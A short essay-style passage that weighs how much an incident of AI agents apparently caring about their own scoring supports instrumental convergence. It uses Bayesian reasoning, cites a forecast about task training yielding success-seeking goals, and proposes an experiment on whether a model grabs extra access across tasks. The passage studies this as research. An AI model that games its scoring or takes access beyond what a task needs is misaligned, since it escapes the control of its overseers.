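An observation supports a thesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the thesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks instrumental convergence is as likely to be true as false. If they would have expected an incident like this with 60% probability if it were true and 50% if it were false, the incident should raise their confidence only from 50% to about 55%. If the figures were 60% and 5%, their confidence should rise to 92%. People who regard the incident as strong evidence and people who regard it as irrelevant may just disagree about how likely it would have been if the thesis were false, and hardly anyone wrote down that estimate beforehand.

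Turner and colleagues and Tarsney have given exact versions of the definition, so Arepo goes too far in suspecting that it can't be fixed. But those versions reveal little about a particular trained model.

More specific forecasts deserve more of the credit. Astral Codex Ten points to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, which argued that training models to complete tasks would give them goals based on succeeding at those tasks. The forecast specifies a cause and a kind of goal, and the agents' apparent interest in their own scoring fits it well. It could also have been wrong, for example if agents trained this way had given up when they couldn't solve a problem within the rules.

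Researchers could test convergence in much the same way. They could give one model 100 unrelated tasks, each with the same opportunity to gain extra access, and vary whether the access would help. If the model took the access in 90 tasks when it helped and in five when it didn't, that would be strong evidence that different goals were leading it to the same means. If it took the access about equally often either way, the cause would more likely be habit or imitation. If it took the access only when the instructions hinted at it, the experiment would mostly have measured obedience.
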